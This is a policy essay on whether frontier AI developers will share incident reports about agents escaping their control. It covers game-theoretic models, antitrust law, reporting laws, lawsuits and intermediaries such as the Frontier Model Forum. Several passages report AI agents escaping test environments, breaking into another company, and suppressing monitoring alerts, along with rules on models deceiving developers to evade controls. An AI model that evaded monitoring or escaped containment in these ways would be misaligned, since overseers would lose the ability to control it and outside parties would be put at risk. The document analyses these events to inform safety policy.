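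Neither model includes incident reports, but the prize may affect sharing in a way that the effective discount factor leaves out. So far, the end of the race has mattered only because it stops the flow of reports. If A can also improve its chance of winning by leaving B unwarned, it has more reason to withhold. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to A, and withholding one report raises A's chance of winning by three percentage points because B loses weeks to an accident. Withholding then gains A 5 instead of 2. If both developers share, their effects on the race cancel out, and cooperation is still worth 4 a quarter to each. With q = 0.2, the lowest δ at which A shares rises from 0.71 to 0.86, even though the race is no more likely to end.

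The 2020 paper treats refusing to share with careless rivals as one way of punishing them. In the case it solves exactly, the punishment slows both developers so much that neither can finish, and careful behaviour then prevails wherever it is better for the group. Cutting off incident reports would rarely slow a competitor that much. The paper also finds that punishment can hold back useful innovation, while rewards, such as sharing knowledge with careful developers, avoid that problem. Sharing incident reports could be such a reward if the sender can tell which rivals are careful.

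Some simulated races are less discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less careless behaviour when a few players had many connections and most had few. When connections were spread evenly, the results hardly changed. The leading AI developers all compete with each other, so the evenly connected version is probably closer to their situation.

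Developers that test each other's models might find faults but also discover how close the race is, which could lead them to take more risks. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams with different abilities that choose how many precautions to skip in order to finish first. In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's abilities. Knowledge of abilities matters because teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to take risks, while a team that knows it is far ahead has less need to. Whether cross-testing makes developers safer overall would depend on how many faults they find and how close they turn out to be.

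### Leaders, laggards and a visible finish

Cooperation is easier to sustain when the race has a constant 25% chance of ending each quarter than when both developers know the end date. Suppose A and B both know that one of them will have a decisive lead after the fourth quarter. Neither has a selfish reason to share in that quarter, because there is no later cooperation to protect. Both know this in the third quarter, so neither has a selfish reason to share then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter.

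Strictly selfish developers would stop sharing today if both were sure that, from some known quarter onwards, the race would be too close to its end for sharing to continue. They wouldn't need to know exactly when the race would end. Real companies may not reason so far ahead, and some doubt about the timing would let them continue for a while. But a developer that announces when it expects to build a decisive system could weaken its rivals' reasons to cooperate long before that date.

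The lead also affects which developer wants to leave. If A is well ahead, it has little to learn from B, much like the steelmaker Quanex among the other minimills. B may want to continue because A's reports are so useful to it, but the developer with less to gain decides whether the exchange continues.

A lead does less harm to the arrangement if it changes hands often, because A's reason to share weakens when A believes its lead will last. Suppose a rival's reports are worth 3 to whichever developer is ahead and 9 to whichever is behind, and each is ahead about half the time. If the lead changes often, A can expect B's reports to be worth 6 on average, so the threshold stays close to 0.71 even in a quarter when A is ahead.

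A laggard that expects to drop out is also a poor partner. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartel members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to maintain collusion, whereas changes in market interest rates seemed to have no effect on otherwise stable cartels. A developer that is about to sell itself or stop building advanced models has little future cooperation to lose. Staff who know about the arrangement will also soon be working elsewhere.

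### Adding more developers

Each new member of a price-fixing cartel takes a share of the same profits. In the simplest model that Levenstein and Suslow describe, where members notice cheating at once, n equal firms can hold a cartel together only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

Incident reports don't run out in this way. A can send the same report to B and to a third developer, C, and receive reports from both. If C's reports are as useful as B's, and A loses as much by telling C as by telling B, then A's gains and losses both double and the basic threshold doesn't change. C's reports may be less useful than B's if B has already described the same faults.

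Adding a member harms secrecy more. With 20 insiders at each company, a third member raises the number of people who know from 40 to 60 and the chance of exposure within a year from 33% to 45%. A then needs q to be at least 32%, or at least 40% with five companies.

Larger groups are also harder to police. If details from A's report appear in a newspaper and only B received it, A knows that the leak came from B or from its own staff. In a group of five, A has four other companies to suspect. A could stop sending reports to all of them, which would punish at least three that had probably done nothing wrong. Or it could cut off only the company it suspects, but another member might pass the reports on to that company.

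Leaving a developer out is also risky. If A and B invite a strong newcomer to join the arrangement and it refuses, it can expose them. If they say nothing, the newcomer may repeat an accident that they already know how to prevent, and some of the damage may reach them.

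## Antitrust, reporting duties and lawsuits

A newcomer that its rivals leave out could also complain to a competition authority that they are keeping valuable safety information to themselves. The law can make sharing more or less attractive. In the running example, A shares if δ is at least 0.71. If fear of an antitrust suit raises A's loss from sharing from 2 to 3, the threshold rises to 0.83. A reporting law can reduce that loss, because telling B about an incident gives away less once A has had to tell a regulator. If the loss falls to 1, the threshold falls to 0.50.

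### Safety facts and release dates

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose developer A tells developer B that an agent escaped through a package server. B closes the same gap in its own systems and still releases its next model whenever it likes. The two compete as hard as before, so a court would probably see little wrong with the exchange. Suppose they also agree that neither will release a new model before March. Customers have to wait, and neither company needs to worry that the other will get ahead. A court could treat this as a limit on output, even if both companies only wanted time for safety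 tests.

A single report can contain both kinds of information. B needs to know which component failed, but not that A plans to sell the model in June. A can easily leave out the date, but it is harder to avoid revealing how capable the model is.

A can also pause development by itself, and B can read about it and decide to pause too, because the law forbids agreements, not similar decisions. But if both pause in the same week after a private meeting, a plaintiff will cite the meeting as evidence of an agreement.

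Antitrust authorities have challenged some technical cooperation between carmakers and allowed some. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American manufacturers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay fitting them. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Both cases concerned holding back a safety feature, whereas AI developers who agreed to slow down would be holding back a risky product. It isn't clear how much this difference would help them in an American court, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public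 safety as a reason for engineers to stop competing on price.

The clearest guidance from US agencies on information sharing concerns cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that companies were reluctant to exchange information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts. Their statement covered technical facts such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans.

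Guidance of this kind doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so Congress turned much of it into law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act would probably protect a description of the software flaw that an agent exploited, but it might not protect an account of why the model tried to escape. The act was due to expire on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives had voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

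### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies objected that it could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for one.

Antitrust officials were also sceptical, in remarks collected by a legal analysis on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing law covers dangerous products and makes no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought the existing rules left enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan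 Kanter, who used to run the department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

These people were partly answering different questions. Kanter's point is strong if A wants to tell B about a package server, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree to stop training larger models for six months. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials had much more reason to resist that than the exchange of technical facts.

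U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already drafted an antitrust exemption. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about certain serious AI risks, including the risk that people lose the ability to oversee or contain a system. Companies could also agree to delay development or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public.

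The bill doesn't require notice for an exchange of information, so two developers could share incidents in secret without breaking antitrust law, as long as they acted in good faith and only for safety. But if someone sued, they would have to prove both. A company that received reports would also need internal controls to limit their use for other purposes, such as judging how far ahead its rival was. Developers that kept no records to hide the arrangement would find all this very hard to prove.

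The exemption's path through Congress is not entirely clear. Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, offered a version for the House defence bill (the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had got the exemption into the defence bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record for 13 July 2026 shows only that Schiff and Banks submitted it as an amendment, which the Senate set aside without a vote. The next day, the Senate did not get enough votes to begin debating the defence bill. Schiff and Banks introduced the exemption as a separate bill on 23 July.

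No exemption appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. The final defence bill could still change, because members of Congress were then still trying to attach other measures to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Woodward's department had reportedly considered updating its guidance. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick answers to companies' questions.

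The Defense Production Act already allows the government to shield agreements between competitors from antitrust law when they serve national defence. The president initiates the agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less restrictive would work. The government must ordinarily publish the text, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Competitors might be able to keep parts of their cooperation confidential under these rules, but they could not hide its existence.

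It is hard to tell how much antitrust law stops developers from sharing. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members can barely discuss how to detect distillation by foreign rivals and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Google publicly supported the Schiff–Banks bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). But a company that does not want to help its rivals can easily cite legal risk as its reason. The Just Security article, whose authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also keep developers from cooperating.

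Even so, caution alone can do damage, because a warning that waits for lawyers' approval may reach B too late. The lawyers also worry about private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses even if the Justice Department doesn't object to the exchange.

### What developers must report

Antitrust law limits the information developers may share with each other, and incident-reporting laws require them to report certain incidents to governments. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

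| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
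| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records requests | Broadly similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets |

SB 53 requires incident reports only in narrow circumstances. No one has reported injuries from the July break-in at Hugging Face, so loss of control alone probably didn't require a report. The rule on catastrophic harm covers events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

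SB 53's rule on deception is the only California rule that clearly covers some near misses. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke this behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Such an incident might qualify, but only if the agent was being deceptive and the risk of catastrophe had clearly risen.

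The next table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of incident. It leaves out other laws that might apply, such as those on breaches of personal data.

| Incident | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops an agent just before it escapes | Usually no report, unless the agent deceived the developer as described above | Usually no report |
| An agent escapes but harms nobody | The same | Usually no report |
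| An agent breaks into another company and injures nobody | Often no report | Possibly, within 5 days under the code |
| Loss of control kills or injures someone | Report | Report if the harm is serious enough |

The European entries are less certain for unreleased models. The voluntary code also binds only companies that signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, but Meta refused.

Developers can therefore lawfully keep most near misses and many escapes to themselves, or share them only with a rival. Repeated dealing also gives developers the least incentive to share these incidents.

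Even when a report is compulsory, B doesn't learn much from it. California's emergency office can pass reports to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymous annual summary. To warn B in time, A has to contact B directly. The three laws don't prevent A from sending B the technical part of the report on the same day.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. An early draft of a federal law proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

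Several federal proposals would go further than the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would make developers report safety incidents and submit to outside review, and would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November to expand incident reporting. Senator Mark Warner proposed a voluntary reporting system in July. Anthropic's draft bill would send reports of major incidents to the Department of Commerce and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report imminent dangers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). All of these proposals would inform the government, but none would clearly give a developer's competitors the details.

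### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A report that A sends to B may end up in court even if both companies keep their promises. In a lawsuit or investigation, the other side can demand relevant documents, a process lawyers call discovery, and B's promise of confidentiality doesn't allow it to refuse. Once B has a copy, investigators can get the report from either company.

A's lawyers can often protect their advice about an incident from disclosure, but not the underlying facts, and A usually loses that protection if it sends the advice to a competitor. The two companies also can't safely rely on auto-deleting messages. Once either expects a lawsuit or investigation, it generally has to preserve relevant records, and a court can punish it for letting them be deleted.

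California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows how this legal exposure arises. It was the first state suit over that summer's cyberattacks, and other attorneys general were also investigating, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta states that OpenAI itself told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents.

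Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. He doesn't identify the recipients, so his account isn't evidence that OpenAI was warning its rivals. But a private report to Anthropic or Google would be the same type of document, and a more detailed one would be more useful to the state.

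The suit rests on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so Bonta doesn't need to show that OpenAI missed a deadline under SB 53. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and endangered other people's systems. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major developer has found the same problem and that it had been open about its own. No court had yet tested either account.

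B may have legal troubles of its own. In September, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That month an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating several AI developers, including both companies. Investigators looking into one company could find its file on another.

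### What investors have to know

OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring another set of disclosure rules. A company that lists its shares in the United States can be liable to investors if its offering document misstates an important fact or misleads them by leaving one out. A fact is important if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. Eighty losses of control could well meet that test, even if one blocked escape might not.

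Warning investors about a risk isn't always enough if the company knows the problem has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and decided not to announce it. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the flaw became public, and an appeals court allowed much of the case to proceed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Google staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, which made the silence look deliberate.

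An AI developer with a covert arrangement would have to decide whether its own hidden incidents and the arrangement itself were important to investors. The arrangement might be, because its exposure could bring antitrust suits. Bankers and lawyers preparing the company's stock market listing would also ask about both, and the company would have to let more people in on the secret or lie and risk committing fraud.

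### Employees who report incidents

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

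Other laws fill some of the gaps. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety to a supervisor or public body. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, they also protect people who go to the press. US law protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, can pay people 10% to 30% of large penalties that result from their information. If A lied to investors about an escape, an engineer could earn a great deal by reporting the lie.

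These rights help employees who go to the authorities much more than those who warn a competitor. SB 53 does not protect an engineer at A who quietly warns a friend at B. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity only for confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers about a suspected violation, and for certain court filings. A could fire her and perhaps sue her, even if her warning prevented an accident. The informal trading that von Hippel found among steel engineers is riskier when the employer hasn't approved it.

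### When a threat becomes extortion

If B tells A that it will publish A's secrets, B may be committing a crime even if the secrets are true and B is free to publish them. US federal law prohibits threats to damage a company's reputation in order to extort money or something else of value. California's extortion law covers threats to expose a secret. Much depends on what B demands:

- **"Pay us, or we publish."** This is a standard case of extortion.
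- **"Delay your next model, or we publish."** This is nearly as dangerous for B, because a delay would help it win customers. If A agreed, the delay might also break antitrust law.
- **"Send the reports you promised, or we publish."** This is less certain. Some federal courts ask whether the person making the threat has a plausible right to what they demand, and whether the threat has a real connection to that right. A signed contract would help B show both. An unwritten covert promise would help much less.
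- **"Fix this fault within 90 days, or we publish."** B asks for nothing for itself, and security researchers routinely set such deadlines. This is probably lawful if B is sincere.

B can also stop sending its own reports. This is by far the safest penalty, because B generally has no duty to help A. The law therefore leaves developers free to threaten to stop cooperating, but makes it dangerous to state a threat to reveal a damaging secret. This makes such secrets weaker security for a promise, since a clear threat works better than an unspoken one, as explained earlier.

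### When joint silence becomes concealment

A developer usually has no duty to report a rival's incident. SB 53, for example, requires each developer to report incidents involving its own models. B could report the escape of A's model to the emergency office through the law's public channel, but B doesn't break SB 53 by keeping quiet.

The position changes if B helps A hide something that A must report, or if B lies to investigators or destroys records to obstruct them. In 2016, hackers stole data on millions of Uber's users while the FTC was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Both sides wanted the theft kept secret, but this gave Sullivan no defence. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony,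 and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

A mutual promise of silence can also raise an antitrust problem. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. Each dentist could have refused alone, but by agreeing to refuse together they deprived insurers of the chance to find a dentist who would send them. If A and B agree that neither will tell customers about escapes, a court could take a similar view. A narrower promise, that B won't pass on A's technical details but A remains free to publish them, would be much easier to defend.

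### Whether the law deters sharing or secrecy

Bonta's complaint supports both answers. He criticises OpenAI for withholding information, which should make other developers more reluctant to hide incidents. But he also draws on OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled their monitoring, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that every written account of a failure can be used in the next lawsuit.

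The argument that the law mainly deters secrecy is strongest for incidents that harm outsiders. Somebody else already knows about them, a reporting duty may apply, and a cover-up can lead to worse charges than the incident itself. Investors can sue a developer for staying silent, and employees who report the concealment have some protection. A developer that has told a regulator about such an incident also has less reason to hide it from a rival.

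The law probably does more to discourage developers from sharing near misses than from hiding them. A developer that keeps a contained escape to itself usually breaks no reporting law. If it writes to a rival, it creates a second copy for investigators to find, and its lawyers may worry about antitrust even when the exchange is lawful. Near misses are probably much more common than incidents that hurt people, so this deterrent seems to be the law's larger effect on incident-sharing in late 2026. The Justice Department could reduce the antitrust worry by listing the technical facts that developers may exchange, but the list wouldn't keep their reports out of a lawsuit like California's.

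## Confidential sharing through a third party

A developer that doesn't want a rival to have records of its failures can report them to a third party that collects reports from competitors and passes on only what they agreed to share. An organisation with an office and staff is hard to hide, so these arrangements are usually confidential rather than covert.

### What an intermediary changes

The intermediary can remove A's name before anyone else reads the report. Suppose A loses 2 by reporting an incident to B, of which 0.5 is staff time and 1.5 comes from B knowing the failure was A's. If B can never work out who sent the report, A loses only 0.5. With q = 0.2, the lowest δ at which A shares falls from 0.71 to 0.31. If B guesses correctly half the time, A loses 1.25 on average and the threshold is 0.57.

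In such a small industry, B may often guess correctly. If six developers belong to the scheme, B can rule itself out, which leaves five suspects. If only two of them run agents in that kind of test environment, B has a 50% chance of naming the right one.

Even imperfect anonymity helps when several developers could send the same warning. In the earlier example, A and C had the same near miss, but B had only a 36% chance of hearing about it because A and C each hoped the other would warn B. If partial anonymity cuts the sender's loss from 2 to 1.25, that chance rises to 75%.

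The intermediary's staff can also notice a missing report that no single rival would notice. If three members report that agents escaped through the same package server, and A uses that server but has reported nothing, the staff can ask A about it. A may have had no escapes, but it now has to search its logs or risk telling a lie that is discovered later. If such questions raise q from 0.2 to 0.3, the threshold falls again, from 0.57 to 0.47.

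Anonymity also makes cheating harder to punish. B can't stop sharing with a partner that withholds incidents if it doesn't know which partner that is. So the intermediary has to keep track of who reports, and members have to let it suspend a developer that doesn't. Shared fate makes the threat of suspension harder to believe, as it does between two developers.

Members also lose their hold over each other, because the intermediary has the damaging files. This matters less when members lose less by reporting. At δ = 0.65 and q = 0.2, A needed a hostage worth 4 before it would report directly to B, but if it loses only 1.25 by reporting, it will report without one. But a thief or someone with a subpoena could get every member's incident reports from one place. The intermediary could limit this risk by deleting the member's name from each report after checking it and keeping a separate tally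 of how many reports each member has sent.

### From A's report to everyone's warning

Suppose an agent at A escapes through a package server. Two days later, an engineer fills in a form that A's lawyers approved months earlier. She reports the server software, its version and settings, and the steps the agent took, but leaves out the model's name, test scores and release date.

An analyst at the intermediary phones her to ask whether the agent needed a password, then removes anything that points to A. He rewrites the report in his own words, since A's engineers may use terms that would identify it. He also searches older reports and finds that another member's agent had read the same server's logs in the spring. Together the two reports suggest that the software's default setting is at fault, and neither developer could have known that alone.

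A checks the draft for remaining clues. On Friday every member's security team receives a warning that names the software and the setting, explains how to change it, and describes what to look for in old logs. Two weeks later the analyst asks each member what it found. B has discovered that one of its agents got out the same way in June, and sends in a report.

The analyst has to decide how much detail to remove. If he removes too much, the report will be too vague to help B, and if he removes too little, B will know that it came from A. He also has to work fast, because B may be about to run the same test. He could send the setting at once and the explanation later.

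### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The best-documented scheme of this kind among AI developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what they could share. During that time it also tried simpler kinds of sharing, such as making sure that researchers at the other companies heard about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published.

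The agreement covers three categories of information. None of them explicitly mentions an agent escaping its developer's control, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Does A's escape fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Perhaps, but the flaw was in A's test environment, not its model |
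| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of an attack | Probably not, since these are attacks on models, not by them |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; hacking; model autonomy | Partly, as evidence of what the model can do |

A could therefore probably report an escape to the other members as a sign of model autonomy. But the report wouldn't necessarily mention the misconfigured server, which is what B most needs to know about. The agreement seems designed mainly for dangers from outsiders or from a model's abilities, and less for developers' own mistakes.

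The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, in which a developer notifies an authority after a specific event. It argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and warns that companies will hold back if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. Both arguments are plausible, though they also serve the interests of companies that would prefer not to have strict reporting laws.

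The same document, published in May, sets out the safeguards. Members may use what they learn only for nine purposes, such as improving safety tests, fixing weaknesses in their own systems and planning for incidents. The Forum also says it has built legal and technical systems that protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It has not publicly explained how it would detect B using A's report to judge how far ahead A was.

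In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that members had shared information, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with AI developers outside its membership.

The update contains no figures, so readers can't tell how many items were shared, how many came from each company, or how many led to a fix. One company could have supplied nearly everything. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without examples that an outsider could check.

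The published descriptions also mention no duty to report a particular incident, no deadline and no penalty for silence. Independent researchers and developers outside the Forum don't receive the information.

The break-ins of summer 2026 are a weak test of the scheme. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure. It would probably have started sooner if a detailed private warning had reached it first, but such a warning might have arrived at about the same time as the disclosure. Irregular, the testing contractor, may have been a more effective intermediary, since it ran the test environments and therefore knew whom to alert.

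### What aviation did about near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

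The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from individual pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts read each report, phone the sender if necessary, then return the part with the sender's name on it and keep no copy.

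If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, she can use the returned slip to prove that she filed a report within ten days. The FAA then usually won't fine her or suspend her licence, as long as the mistake was unintentional and she has no other recent violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached.

Airlines themselves contribute to a newer system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007.

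| | ASRS | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies information** | Individual aviation workers | Airlines, from flight recordings and staff reports |
| **Who receives it** | NASA | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation |
| **Protection** | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake | No use in FAA enforcement; rivals see only combined figures |
| **Scale** | Roughly 100,000 reports a year | More than 40 airlines, with nearly all US airline flights |

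ASIAS has a high q because aircraft record every flight automatically. An airline would have to tamper with the data to hide a dangerous approach, whereas a pilot can choose not to report one to NASA. AI developers could copy this by sending automatic records from their test environments to an intermediary, but those records would reveal far more about their models than a written report does.

It is hard to tell how much safer either system has made flying. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But ASIAS existed for only the last year or so of that decade, and airlines were also installing better terrain and collision warnings. The number of ASRS reports can't measure safety by itself, because it might rise when flying becomes more dangerous or just when people become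 more willing to report. The value of ASRS is easier to see when NASA passes on a particular hazard, such as confusing airport signs, for someone to fix.

A warning can also fail to prompt action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times in a little over three years. This information was already on record, some of it from voluntary reports, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

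The immunity may also be hard to copy. A pilot values the regulator's promise because she fears the regulator, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer. An ASRS for AI would have to stop A from firing her for filing a report, which is a larger step than waiving a fine.

### Members who only listen

American industries began setting up similar centres for cybersecurity in the late 1990s, after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged them to. Banks, hospitals and power companies each have an information sharing and analysis centre, where members report attacks and receive warnings about attacks on others. Companies should find it easier to report cyberattacks than AI escapes, because a company reporting a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime.

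Many members still receive more information than they share. The clearest figures come from a related programme, in which the Department of Homeland Security automatically distributes signs of attack, such as internet addresses that hackers use. In 2018 the trade publication Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending anything back, though well over a hundred received the data.

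The programme later shrank. The department's inspector general found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. Much of that fall in sharing happened because one federal agency stopped contributing. A scheme can therefore share a lot of information while depending on a single member for much of it, so it would be useful to know how much each member of the Frontier Model Forum contributes.

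A member that receives reports without sending any isn't always cheating. A small hospital, for example, may have no security analysts and nothing to report. But each of the Forum's six members is large enough to run thousands of tests and find its own problems, so none of them has that excuse. With so few members, the staff can also notice if one never sends anything.

In June 2026, President Trump also ordered an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" through which federal agencies would review and share information about vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The clearinghouse could warn developers about a flaw in a package server, but because it is for software flaws, it might not be useful for sharing an explanation of why an agent searched for that flaw.

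### The standards authority and the White House accord

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been planning, could become a stronger intermediary than the Forum. The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but Stan reported that a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. According to 李's summary, the White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

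According to the same summary, a working group was already discussing who would run the authority. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both but had not yet contacted some of the others.

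The authority could require enough detail in incident reports to make vague ones easier to recognise, and the auditors it accredits might see the same fault at more than one company. Some members of the group thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office, might lack the resources to test increasingly complex models, and some wanted additional tests beyond the center's own.

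Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, although Meta already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would help, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations in response to public worry. All of this comes from unnamed sources in September. The authority's launch doesn't appear to have been announced by early December 2026.

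The White House accord of 29 September has a firmer basis, because six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. They agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm noted that this could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

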